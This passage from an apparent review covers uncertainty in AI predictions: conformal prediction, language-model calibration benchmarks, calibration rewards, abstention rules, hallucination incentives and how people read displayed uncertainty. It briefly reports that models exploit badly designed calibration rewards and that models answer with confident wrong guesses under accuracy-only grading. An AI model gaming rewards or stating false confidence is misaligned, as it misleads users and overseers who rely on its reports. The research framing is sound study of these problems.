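Prediction sets are also of little use for the ward score, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome. If a patient's true risk is 20%, a set with 90% coverage for such patients will usually have to include both "will deteriorate" and "won't deteriorate". A range for the risk itself, such as 15% to 25%, would be more useful. But *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) shows that, without assumptions about the population, valid ranges for an individual's probability cannot become arbitrarily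 narrow, however much data the hospital collects.

Exchangeability fails when the population changes. Suppose 90% of patients at one clinic have results within 8 units of the prediction, but only 70% do at a clinic with sicker patients. The display at the second clinic will still show a range of plus or minus 8 units, labeled as 90% coverage. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) shows that a weaker guarantee can still hold, with coverage of at least 1 − α − η, where η is an allowance for the lack of exchangeability, but this helps only if someone can show that η is small.

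Other versions of conformal prediction are designed for changing populations. One gives more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new population, which requires knowing how the two populations differ. Another adjusts the cut-off as outcomes arrive. That could work for 24-hour predictions on a ward, but correcting a five-year cancer forecast would take too long.

### Confidence in language models

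Language models provide several signals of uncertainty. The most direct is the probability of the words in an answer. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Averaging the probabilities of the tokens in the answer gives a measure of confidence, although companies often don't give users access to these probabilities. The measure can also be misleading, because a model that reasons in writing has often reached its answer before stating it, so the final words get a probability close to 1.

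*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36 for this measure on questions that required combining several facts. On those questions, it still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the other measures tested.

Users can also ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model, but the answer may depend on how they phrase the question.

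Another option is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. This takes more computation, and comparing only the wording would count "pulmonary embolism" and "a clot in the lung" as different answers. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids this problem by grouping answers with the same meaning. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is −Σ p_c ln p_c. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. If seven mean a clot and three mean pneumonia, it is 0.61, and if all ten have different meanings, it is 2.3.

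Agreement and semantic entropy both measure consistency, so, like ensembles, they can miss consistent errors. A model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug may give that dose in ten out of ten answers.

Recent measurements mostly use the confidence that models state. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that older models were usually overconfident. The 11 models it tested, released in 2024 and 2025, were on average 88% confident and 79% correct. They were most overconfident on hard tests and tended to be underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people.

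Michael and colleagues wanted to vary the difficulty of a task while keeping the task the same. They asked models to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and a minimum age, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the true chance from US life tables. Models that reason before answering stated an average chance of 53.5%, and the true average was 54.2%. Ordinary chat models stated an average of 66.5%, and the true average was 52.8%.

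ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Someone who picked one of the four options at random and always stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Because the Brier score also rewards accuracy, the gaps between models are not purely differences in calibration.

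Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved problems. The model listed problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and estimated its chance of solving each at 50% or more. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model solved nine, which is impressive, but its probabilities implied that it would solve about 54.

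| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, so the model would have done better by stating 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The ranking was still informative, because the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use these forecasts to decide which problem to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve. The test included no forecasts below 50%, so it did not measure how reliable those would be.

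A model that is well calibrated on exam-style questions may not be well calibrated on much harder ones. A hospital therefore needs to test the model's stated confidence on the kinds of question its staff ask, using the same version of the model that they use.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Part of the problem comes from how developers train models to reason. A common method gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR, in which the model states its confidence q with each answer. Its reward is:

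R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states that chance as q, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². As with the Brier score, the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, q = p. The average reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

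The log score would not work in place of the squared term. A model that was right half the time and stated 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero it could earn by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a small, 7-billion-parameter model in both ways. On questions similar to those in training, the ECE was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with RLCR, with almost the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.40 before either kind of training, 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with RLCR. An average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still large, and the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Training a second model to judge the first model's answers did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.07 on the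 familiar questions and 0.24 on the others, but it requires running two models.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models can exploit badly designed calibration rewards, losing accuracy mainly on harder questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that even a well-designed reward gives a model only an incentive to be calibrated. Developers therefore still have to check the model's calibration on new data.

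### What the numbers leave out

All these methods rely on past cases, so they are least reliable when a new case is unlike any past one. In an example from *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a standard network misidentified photographs of a pelican and a pug, with 87% and 95% confidence. The photographs came from a collection chosen to fool image classifiers.

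Manchingal and colleagues argue that a single probability cannot express ignorance. The chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1 in 52 if the deck is complete, but if the deck may have missing or duplicate cards, "1 in 52" is partly a guess. Bayesian methods start with a prior probability and update it as data arrive, and they object that this prior has to be a definite number even when nobody has any information to base it on. They agree that ensembles estimate uncertainty well, but criticise them because each added model requires more computation.

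Their alternative, which they call epistemic AI, produces sets of probabilities. The output can be a range, such as a risk of 10% to 40%, or a set of weights on groups of answers. For a breathless patient, a model might put a weight of 0.6 on a clot, 0.3 on "a clot or pneumonia" and 0.1 on "any diagnosis". The probability of a clot is then between 60% and 100%, and that of pneumonia is between 0% and 40%. A set-based network also misidentified the pelican and the pug, but with only 4% and 33% confidence. On a standard collection of small images, set-based models detected unfamiliar pictures better than ensembles and Bayesian models did, though this comparison comes from the method's advocates and involved no medical decisions.

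An ensemble also gives a set of probabilities if the display shows every model's answer, so the case against ensembles is weaker than it looks. Conformal prediction arguably mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, although Manchingal and colleagues write that it captures mainly the aleatoric kind. Its sets grow whenever the model makes larger errors on the calibration cases, whatever the cause.

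A range may also leave the doctor unable to decide. If the hospital sends for the emergency team at a risk of 20%, a range of 10% to 40% includes risks on both sides of that threshold. Manchingal and colleagues describe a way to reduce a set to the single probability at its centre, but this discards the information about ignorance the set was meant to preserve. Wide ranges are also hard to prove wrong, and a range of 0% to 100% can never be wrong. To make a falsifiable claim, a developer would have to commit in advance to how wide the ranges will be and how often observed frequencies will fall inside them.

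Measuring a system's uncertainty doesn't help if the system is designed to predict the wrong outcome. *The AI Socratic Paradox in Personalized Clinical Medicine* (Madhukar, 2025) describes Optum's widely used algorithm, which treated the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients often had lower costs than white patients who were no sicker, so the algorithm referred too few of them for extra help. It would have made this mistake even if its cost predictions had been perfectly calibrated for both groups.

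A system can also rest on a wrong model of the situation. Madhukar's example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs for irregular heartbeats around 1990. Doctors had assumed that suppressing the irregular beats would save lives. The drugs did suppress them, but the trial also counted deaths, which revealed that patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than those who didn't. Software that predicted only the drugs' effect on heart rhythm, even with complete accuracy, would have given doctors no reason to doubt the treatment.

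## When a system should answer and when it should abstain

A hospital that trusts its software's probabilities still has to decide when the software should give a verdict and when it should abstain, either leaving the case undecided or passing it to a person. For the breathless patient described earlier, the model's most likely diagnosis was a clot in the lungs, at 55%, so the question is whether the software should report a clot or abstain.

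### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when to abstain is named after C. K. Chow, who analyzed the trade-off between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper. Suppose a wrong verdict carries a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of c. If the best answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p. The system should abstain when this is greater than c, or equivalently when p is below 1 − c.

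If an abstention is a quarter as harmful as an error, the confidence threshold for answering is 75%, and the model should not report a clot. If an abstention is half as harmful, the threshold falls to 50%, and the model should report one. The best answer to a yes-or-no question always has a probability of at least 50%, so the model never has a reason to abstain on such a question if abstaining is at least half as harmful as an error.

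A system with a higher confidence threshold makes fewer errors but also gives fewer answers. Suppose well-calibrated software reads 100 scans. It is 95% confident in 40 of its verdicts, 80% confident in 30, 65% confident in 20 and 50% confident in 10.

| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Share of scans answered | Share of answers that are wrong | Total cost if c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 20% | 20.0 |
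| 65% | 90% | 16.7% | 17.5 |
| 80% | 70% | 11.4% | 15.5 |
| 95% | 40% | 5% | 17.0 |

The total cost is lowest when the software answers the scans at 80% and above, as Chow's rule implies. Researchers call this approach selective prediction and call the share of cases answered "coverage" (unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set). An error rate means little without the share answered, because a developer could advertise an error rate of 5% and leave out that the software gave no verdict on 60 of the 100 scans.

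The rule relies on calibration. If the verdicts given 80% confidence were right only 70% of the time, the software would give verdicts on 30 scans when it should have abstained.

The simple version also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed clot carries a penalty of 10, a false alarm 1 and an abstention 0.5. The system should then say "no clot" if the chance of a clot is below 5%, say "clot" if it is above 50%, and abstain in between.

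### Why language models guess

Language models often answer when they should abstain, which can produce plausible falsehoods called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the cause is the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them, so a model can only learn it from the text. Under some simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

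Later training should correct this, but "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that the usual tests discourage the correction. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might score it below an answer containing factual errors.

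Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and an abstention scores zero, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2). A model that is 80% confident gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% confident loses an average of 0.2 points. This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t, so the confidence threshold is 75%, the same as for the scans.

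Penalizing errors is an old idea, but telling the model the penalty is new. The same model could then guess freely in a quiz but abstain when unsure about a drug dose, where an error would carry a larger penalty.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly all of them, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2%, and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, despite its making almost four times as many errors. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy without that instruction came from abstaining rather than from having less factual knowledge.

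The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on four larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised the same model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55, and it also raised the other three models' scores. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, even though the questions stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

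*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that grading can mark a valid answer wrong because it is missing from the list of accepted answers. Kalai and colleagues concede a larger problem: in real life, people rarely tell a model how confident it should be before it answers.

Evaluators have begun to use this kind of scoring. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) deducts 1 point for each wrong answer on 6,000 questions in fields such as health and law. The best of the 36 models tested scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, and only three scored above zero, which is what a model would score by always abstaining.

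Scores have since risen a great deal. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that leaves out questions that had become too easy, with a score of 67. It got 79% of the questions right, and its score implies that it got about 12% wrong. Of the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer to more than half, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A hospital that wanted answers only above 90% confidence would set the penalty for a wrong answer at 9, and Claude Fable 5.2's answers would then score about −29.

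Developers have done less to penalize wrong answers. According to the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and OpenAI's published rules for its models rank abstaining above a wrong answer without specifying by how much. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists AA-Omniscience among its measures of factuality. But with a one-point penalty, answering gives a better expected score than abstaining even at 51% confidence, which is far too low for a drug dose.

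OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. That is correct, but a model that never answered would also avoid hallucinations.

### Jülich's assertibility constraint

Chow's rule lets a system answer when it is confident, even if nobody can inspect the grounds for its answer. *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for high-stakes uses. A system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that outsiders can inspect and challenge.

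The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement becomes true only when someone has a proof. For example, nobody knows whether the digit 7 appears infinitely often in π. Most mathematicians would say that it either does or doesn't, but Brouwer would not accept even that without a proof one way or the other.

Jülich's system can therefore output Asserted, Denied or Undetermined. These outputs describe whether the system is entitled to make a claim, and the claim may be true or false in any of the three cases. A certificate contains the claim, the evidence or calculation behind it, the assumptions, the cases it applies to, the date, the software version and the origin of the data. An auditor must be able to check the certificate without relying on the vendor's word. A contract declared in advance sets the standard of evidence, the threshold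 and the amount of computation the system may use.

In the simplest version, the system calculates a range for the strength of the evidence. It asserts the claim if the whole range is at or above the threshold, denies it if the whole range is below, and otherwise returns Undetermined.

In Jülich's example, people ask a chatbot whether a minister took bribes over oil leases. The threshold is 0.7. After the first press reports, the range is 0.42 to 0.81, so the chatbot returns Undetermined, where an ordinary system might have given a single estimate of 0.73 and called the allegation likely. A congressional report then moves the range to 0.76 to 0.84 and changes the status to Asserted. If the report had cleared the minister, the range might have been 0.12 to 0.29, and the status would have been Denied.

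This scheme is flawed because a range of 0.55 to 0.65 would also produce Denied, although the evidence leans towards guilt. Failing to meet the standard for asserting a claim does not by itself justify denying it. A second, lower threshold for denial would fix this, much as the clot-detection software needed separate thresholds of 5% and 50%.

When the system abstains, it has to give one of four reason codes:

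- **Evidence:** public sources exist but do not yet justify a verdict either way.
- **Scope:** the case falls outside the contract, or nobody can verify whom it concerns or where the data came from.
- **Model:** the calculated range falls on both sides of the threshold.
- **Compute:** the system used up its computing allowance before it found a certificate.

These codes are useful because they call for different responses. A doctor who sees the evidence code might order another test, while one who sees the scope code has reason to check that the record belongs to the right patient.

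Jülich also proves a short lemma. Suppose a system must always answer yes or no, and every verdict comes with a sound certificate, meaning one that establishes the verdict. Then anyone can settle any question in the system's scope by running the system and checking the certificate. So if the scope includes even one question that the permitted methods cannot settle, the system must sometimes abstain or give a verdict without a sound certificate.

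The result, which Jülich calls elementary, doesn't show how often a system will need to abstain. A system could certify every verdict if the certificate had to prove only that the computer calculated 0.73 and that 0.73 exceeds 0.7. The system needs to abstain when the certificate has to establish something harder, for example that the verdict would stay the same despite small errors in the data.

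Unlike a confidence threshold, Jülich's rule requires a system to show its grounds for an answer. A well-calibrated system that is 99% sure would answer under almost any version of Chow's rule, but under Jülich's it must return Undetermined if it cannot show those grounds. He insists that this status is not a setting for the developer to tune, but that is true only while the contract stays fixed. A vendor could cut the computing allowance so that the system abstains more often and the vendor avoids blame, or loosen the requirements for a certificate so that it abstains less. Jülich recognises this and wants outsiders to audit any changes.

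He also allows a certificate to include statistical guarantees, such as those from conformal prediction. A 90% range misses the true value about one time in ten, so a verdict based on one is arguably closer to Chow's rule with published documentation than to a proof. The documentation is still useful because it gives outsiders something specific to dispute.

### What a certificate establishes

Interval bound propagation could provide a certificate for an image classifier's answer. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a small range around it and calculates the range of scores that could result. Suppose the score for melanoma must lie between 4.1 and 5.0, and the score for a harmless mole between 2.0 and 3.6. No change to the photograph within those pixel ranges could reverse the order, so the software may report melanoma. If the melanoma range were 3.2 to 5.4, the two score ranges would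 overlap and the software would have to abstain.

This certificate proves only that the classifier would give slightly different photographs the same label. Jülich accepts that a certificate does not guarantee truth. A classifier trained on wrongly labelled moles could receive a valid certificate for a wrong diagnosis. To trust the label, a doctor would also need evidence of how often such labels are correct, and that evidence still depends on the frequencies and probabilities of ordinary validation.

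A sound certificate can mislead in other ways. Optum's algorithm, which used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness, could have correctly certified that a patient's predicted costs were below the cut-off and still misled anyone who took this to mean that the patient was fairly healthy.

Such certificates are also hard to obtain. The ranges tend to widen at each layer of a network, so a large classifier will often have to abstain where an ordinary one would give a confident answer. The strict bounds are too loose to be useful for the largest language models. Jülich suggests a separate component that checks a model's claims against retrieved documents before the model outputs them. Even then, a search that finds no bribery conviction in a court register would justify Denied only if someone had certified that the register was complete for that person and period.

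Jülich leaves the threshold and the standard of evidence to legal, democratic or professional bodies, because mathematics cannot supply them. Two hospitals could therefore adopt different contracts and correctly return different statuses for the same patient. He thinks agreeing on a threshold in a deeply polarised dispute could be as hard as AI alignment.

### When someone has to act anyway

If the software abstains from diagnosing a breathless patient, someone still has to treat the patient or decide to wait. The consequences of abstaining depend on who makes that decision.

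Suppose a specialist who is wrong 10% of the time can take over, and the delay does 5% as much harm as an error. Then c, the expected harm of abstaining relative to an error, is 0.15, and the software should answer only when its confidence is above 85%. At three in the morning, the only alternative may be a junior doctor who is wrong 30% of the time. With the same delay, c is 0.35 and the threshold drops to 65%. If a hospital's staffing changes this way, a single threshold will be wrong for part of the day.

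Hospitals can also overestimate how many errors deferral to clinicians prevents, because cases that are hard for software may be hard for people too. Suppose software defers the 300 scans it is least sure of to a radiologist, and would have misread 75 of them. If the radiologist misreads 10% of all scans, the hospital might expect 30 errors and conclude that deferral prevented 45. But if the radiologist misreads 20% of these 300, there will be 60 errors, and deferral will have prevented only 15. The hospital needs to measure clinicians' accuracy on the cases the software defers.

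In *Computer Says*, an editorial in the American Journal of Bioethics, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma argue that medical AI should alert clinicians when a patient's data are missing or when a recommendation depends on the patient's own experience. They add that a very cautious output can be as misleading as an overconfident one if the evidence is strong. They offer no measurements, but Chow's rule supports the point because it assigns a penalty to every abstention, including needless ones.

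The burden of abstentions may fall mainly on certain groups. Jülich warns, also without data, that people who are underrepresented or badly measured in the training data may receive more than their share of abstentions. Suppose software answers 90% of scans from one group and 60% from another, and 5% of its answers are wrong in each. An audit of error rates would show no difference, yet people in the second group would have to wait for a human reader four times as often. Jülich wants institutions to track abstentions by group and guarantee a timely review. Lowering the threshold for answering in the second group would reduce the waiting but probably cause more errors, so the lasting remedy is better data.

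### Hedging

A system can also avoid being wrong by being vague. If a model says that breathlessness "could be a clot, an infection or something less serious", no diagnosis would contradict it. The reply looks like an answer, but anyone scoring the model should count it as an abstention.

Some broad answers are informative. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering a question about a birthday with "sometime in autumn", which rules out about three quarters of the year. Their scoring scheme has no category for such answers, only for right, wrong and "I don't know". Jackson and colleagues add a category for partly correct answers, which score zero, the same as an abstention. One example is a reply of "25" when the correct figure for the heat content of coke is 24.8. This removes the reward for vagueness, but it would also give no credit for "a clot or pneumonia", which could help a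 doctor choose the next test.

A developer's claim about a whole system can be as uninformative as a vague answer, because a system that always hedges or abstains never makes an error. A promise that at most 12% of answers will be wrong is therefore too weak on its own. The developer of the scan-reading software should also promise that it will give a definite verdict on at least 70% of scans.

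## How decision-makers respond when uncertainty is shown

Even if software gives a well-calibrated probability for each scan, a doctor still has to decide how to act on it. A doctor who sees "80% chance of a clot" might treat the patient at once, order another test or ignore the software. Experiments fairly consistently find that people understand uncertainty better in numbers than in words, and that admitting uncertainty reduces trust in a source only slightly. The evidence that people then make better decisions is less consistent.

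### Two official scales

US intelligence agencies follow ICD 203, a directive published as *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. An official estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes in October 2002 was badly wrong and used the language of confidence without explaining it. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led Congress to demand in 2004 that the agencies check how well their analysts express uncertainty. The 2007 version of ICD 203 put this demand into practice.

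Intelligence Community Directive 203 separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for the judgement is. An analyst might think a missile test likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on a single informant. The directive forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because a reader told that "we have low confidence that a test is likely" could easily conclude that a test is improbable.

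A hospital could distinguish between a patient's estimated risk and the confidence in that estimate. A ward screen might show a 20% risk and, on a separate line, "low confidence: the model was trained on few pregnant patients".

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also uses two scales, one for confidence and one for likelihood. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks writers to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement behind it as low, medium or high. Writers combine these ratings into one of five levels of confidence, which are not probabilities. They can also state a likelihood, and if they give one without mentioning confidence, readers may assume that confidence is high.

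The two organisations give the same words different meanings:

| Term | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

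An American intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", but a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's categories also overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% at NATO. A language model trained on documents from all these bodies could use the word in any of these senses, so a developer should say which one applies.

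ICD 203 also has rules that would suit decision support systems. Analysts should, where appropriate, name the indicators that would change their judgement, which is close to what Popper asked of scientists. They must not avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

However, publishing a scale may not ensure that analysts use it. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework, though this is one person's account.

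### What readers take the words to mean

Readers often misunderstand official probability terms even when they can look them up. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) examined how people in Britain and Australia interpreted eight sentences from an IPCC report. The readers had access to the IPCC's table defining the terms and gave their best estimate of the probability each phrase conveyed. Only 27% of the British estimates and 25% of the Australian ones fell within the official ranges.

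The official ranges are part of the problem because they don't match ordinary usage. American readers who saw the words on their own put "likely" at roughly 45% to 65%, almost entirely below the IPCC's range. Ho and colleagues drew up new ranges from the American answers and checked them against the British and Australian answers. Agreement rose to between 40% and 50%, but at least half the estimates still fell outside the intended range.

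Probability phrases work better with their numerical ranges beside them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports. Some readers saw only the words. Others could click a link to the ICD 203 table, or hover over a phrase to see its range. The last group saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

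Readers gave the lowest and highest probability they thought the writer meant, and the researchers measured how much this range overlapped with the official one. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges would share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the hovering text and 66% with brackets. Readers' single best estimates fell inside the official range 59% of the time with words alone and 82% of the time with brackets.

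The link and the hover text failed largely because people didn't use them. Fewer than half of the readers with a link ever clicked it, and those who clicked did so for an average of two of the eight sentences. A hospital that puts its software's error rates on a help page should expect few doctors to read them.

Verbal probability terms may be unnecessary when a report gives numerical ranges. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a reanalysis of the data from Wintle and colleagues, cites an experiment in which 1,202 people read an assessment based on NATO's scale. They understood numerical ranges, with or without accompanying words, better than words alone. Organisations often resist numbers because they fear that a figure will look more scientific than it is. A Canadian intelligence unit that added numbers to its reports from 2004 to 2011 faced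 this objection at first, but its members got used to the numbers.

Wording affects how people respond to uncertainty even when it is given as a number. People view a 10% chance of dying more negatively than a 90% chance of surviving, so Mastrandrea and colleagues advise writers to consider giving both. The effect can be larger when uncertainty is described only in words. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although other participants had assigned the two phrases the same probability.

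### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Studies of how people respond when a system shows its uncertainty often measure trust, reliance or accuracy and then draw conclusions about one of the other two. Trust is a person's belief that a system is dependable. Reliance is what the person does with its output, and it is appropriate when they accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Accuracy is how often the final decision is correct.

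Suppose software reads 100 scans for clots, and 80 of its verdicts are right. Each verdict is either "clot" or "no clot", so a doctor who rejects a wrong verdict ends up with the right one, and a doctor who rejects a right verdict ends up with the wrong one. The results might look like this:

| What the doctor sees | Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | Correct final decisions (of 100) |
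|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 76 | 14 | 82 |
| Verdict and a general warning about errors | 68 | 6 | 82 |
| Verdict and an informative confidence level | 76 | 6 | 90 |

The general warning lowers the doctor's trust, so the doctor accepts far fewer wrong verdicts. Measuring only over-reliance would make the warning look like a success. But the doctor also rejects eight more correct verdicts, and the patients are no better off. The confidence level helps because it shows the doctor which verdicts to doubt.

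Much of the older research concerns trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested the common fear that admitting uncertainty makes the public stop believing experts. It reports five experiments with 5,780 people, on topics such as immigration and global warming. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. The drop occurred mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a remark that the figure might be higher or lower, while a numerical range had little effect on trust.

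That is a good reason for a hospital or government not to hide a range for fear of losing the public's trust. It doesn't show that ranges improve decisions, because the participants had no decision to make.

### Hedges from language models

A language model can express doubt in ordinary sentences, and its wording strongly affects what users believe. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation of its answer and judge the chance that the answer was right. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

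The researchers also had people read explanations that expressed different degrees of certainty. They then used a rule to select, for each question, the explanation whose wording matched the model's own confidence. With these explanations, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This held for all three models, which are now old. However, the researchers selected the explanations after people had answered, so the result shows the possible effect of matched wording, not how people would behave after weeks of using such a system.

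*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured how hedged answers affect people's decisions. The experiment gave 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When those answers used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and answered more accurately themselves. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

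This is some of the better evidence that showing uncertainty can improve decisions, but the participants were members of the public, and a doctor who already knows the answer gains less from a hedge. Hedges also lose their value if a model adds them to every answer, because they then work like the general warning in the table.

### Why better-placed trust may not improve decisions

A confidence level can help people reject wrong answers only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this, because a model that states its average accuracy every time is calibrated.

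The AUROC is the usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds scores mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example of such a limited signal, a model would have to discard more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. A user who ignored doubtful answers to reach the same error rate would lose about as many right ones.

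Showing a model's uncertainty can help people see when to doubt it, but they need knowledge the model lacks to reach a better answer. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict a person's income with help from a model. Showing the model's confidence led people to rely on it more when it was more likely to be right. Their final predictions did not become more accurate, probably because they knew little that the model didn't.

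The best displays of uncertainty seem to show people how to use their own knowledge. A conformal prediction set may do this by listing every answer the software cannot rule out at a chosen level of coverage. For example, a doctor who sees "clot or pneumonia" can look for signs that distinguish the two.

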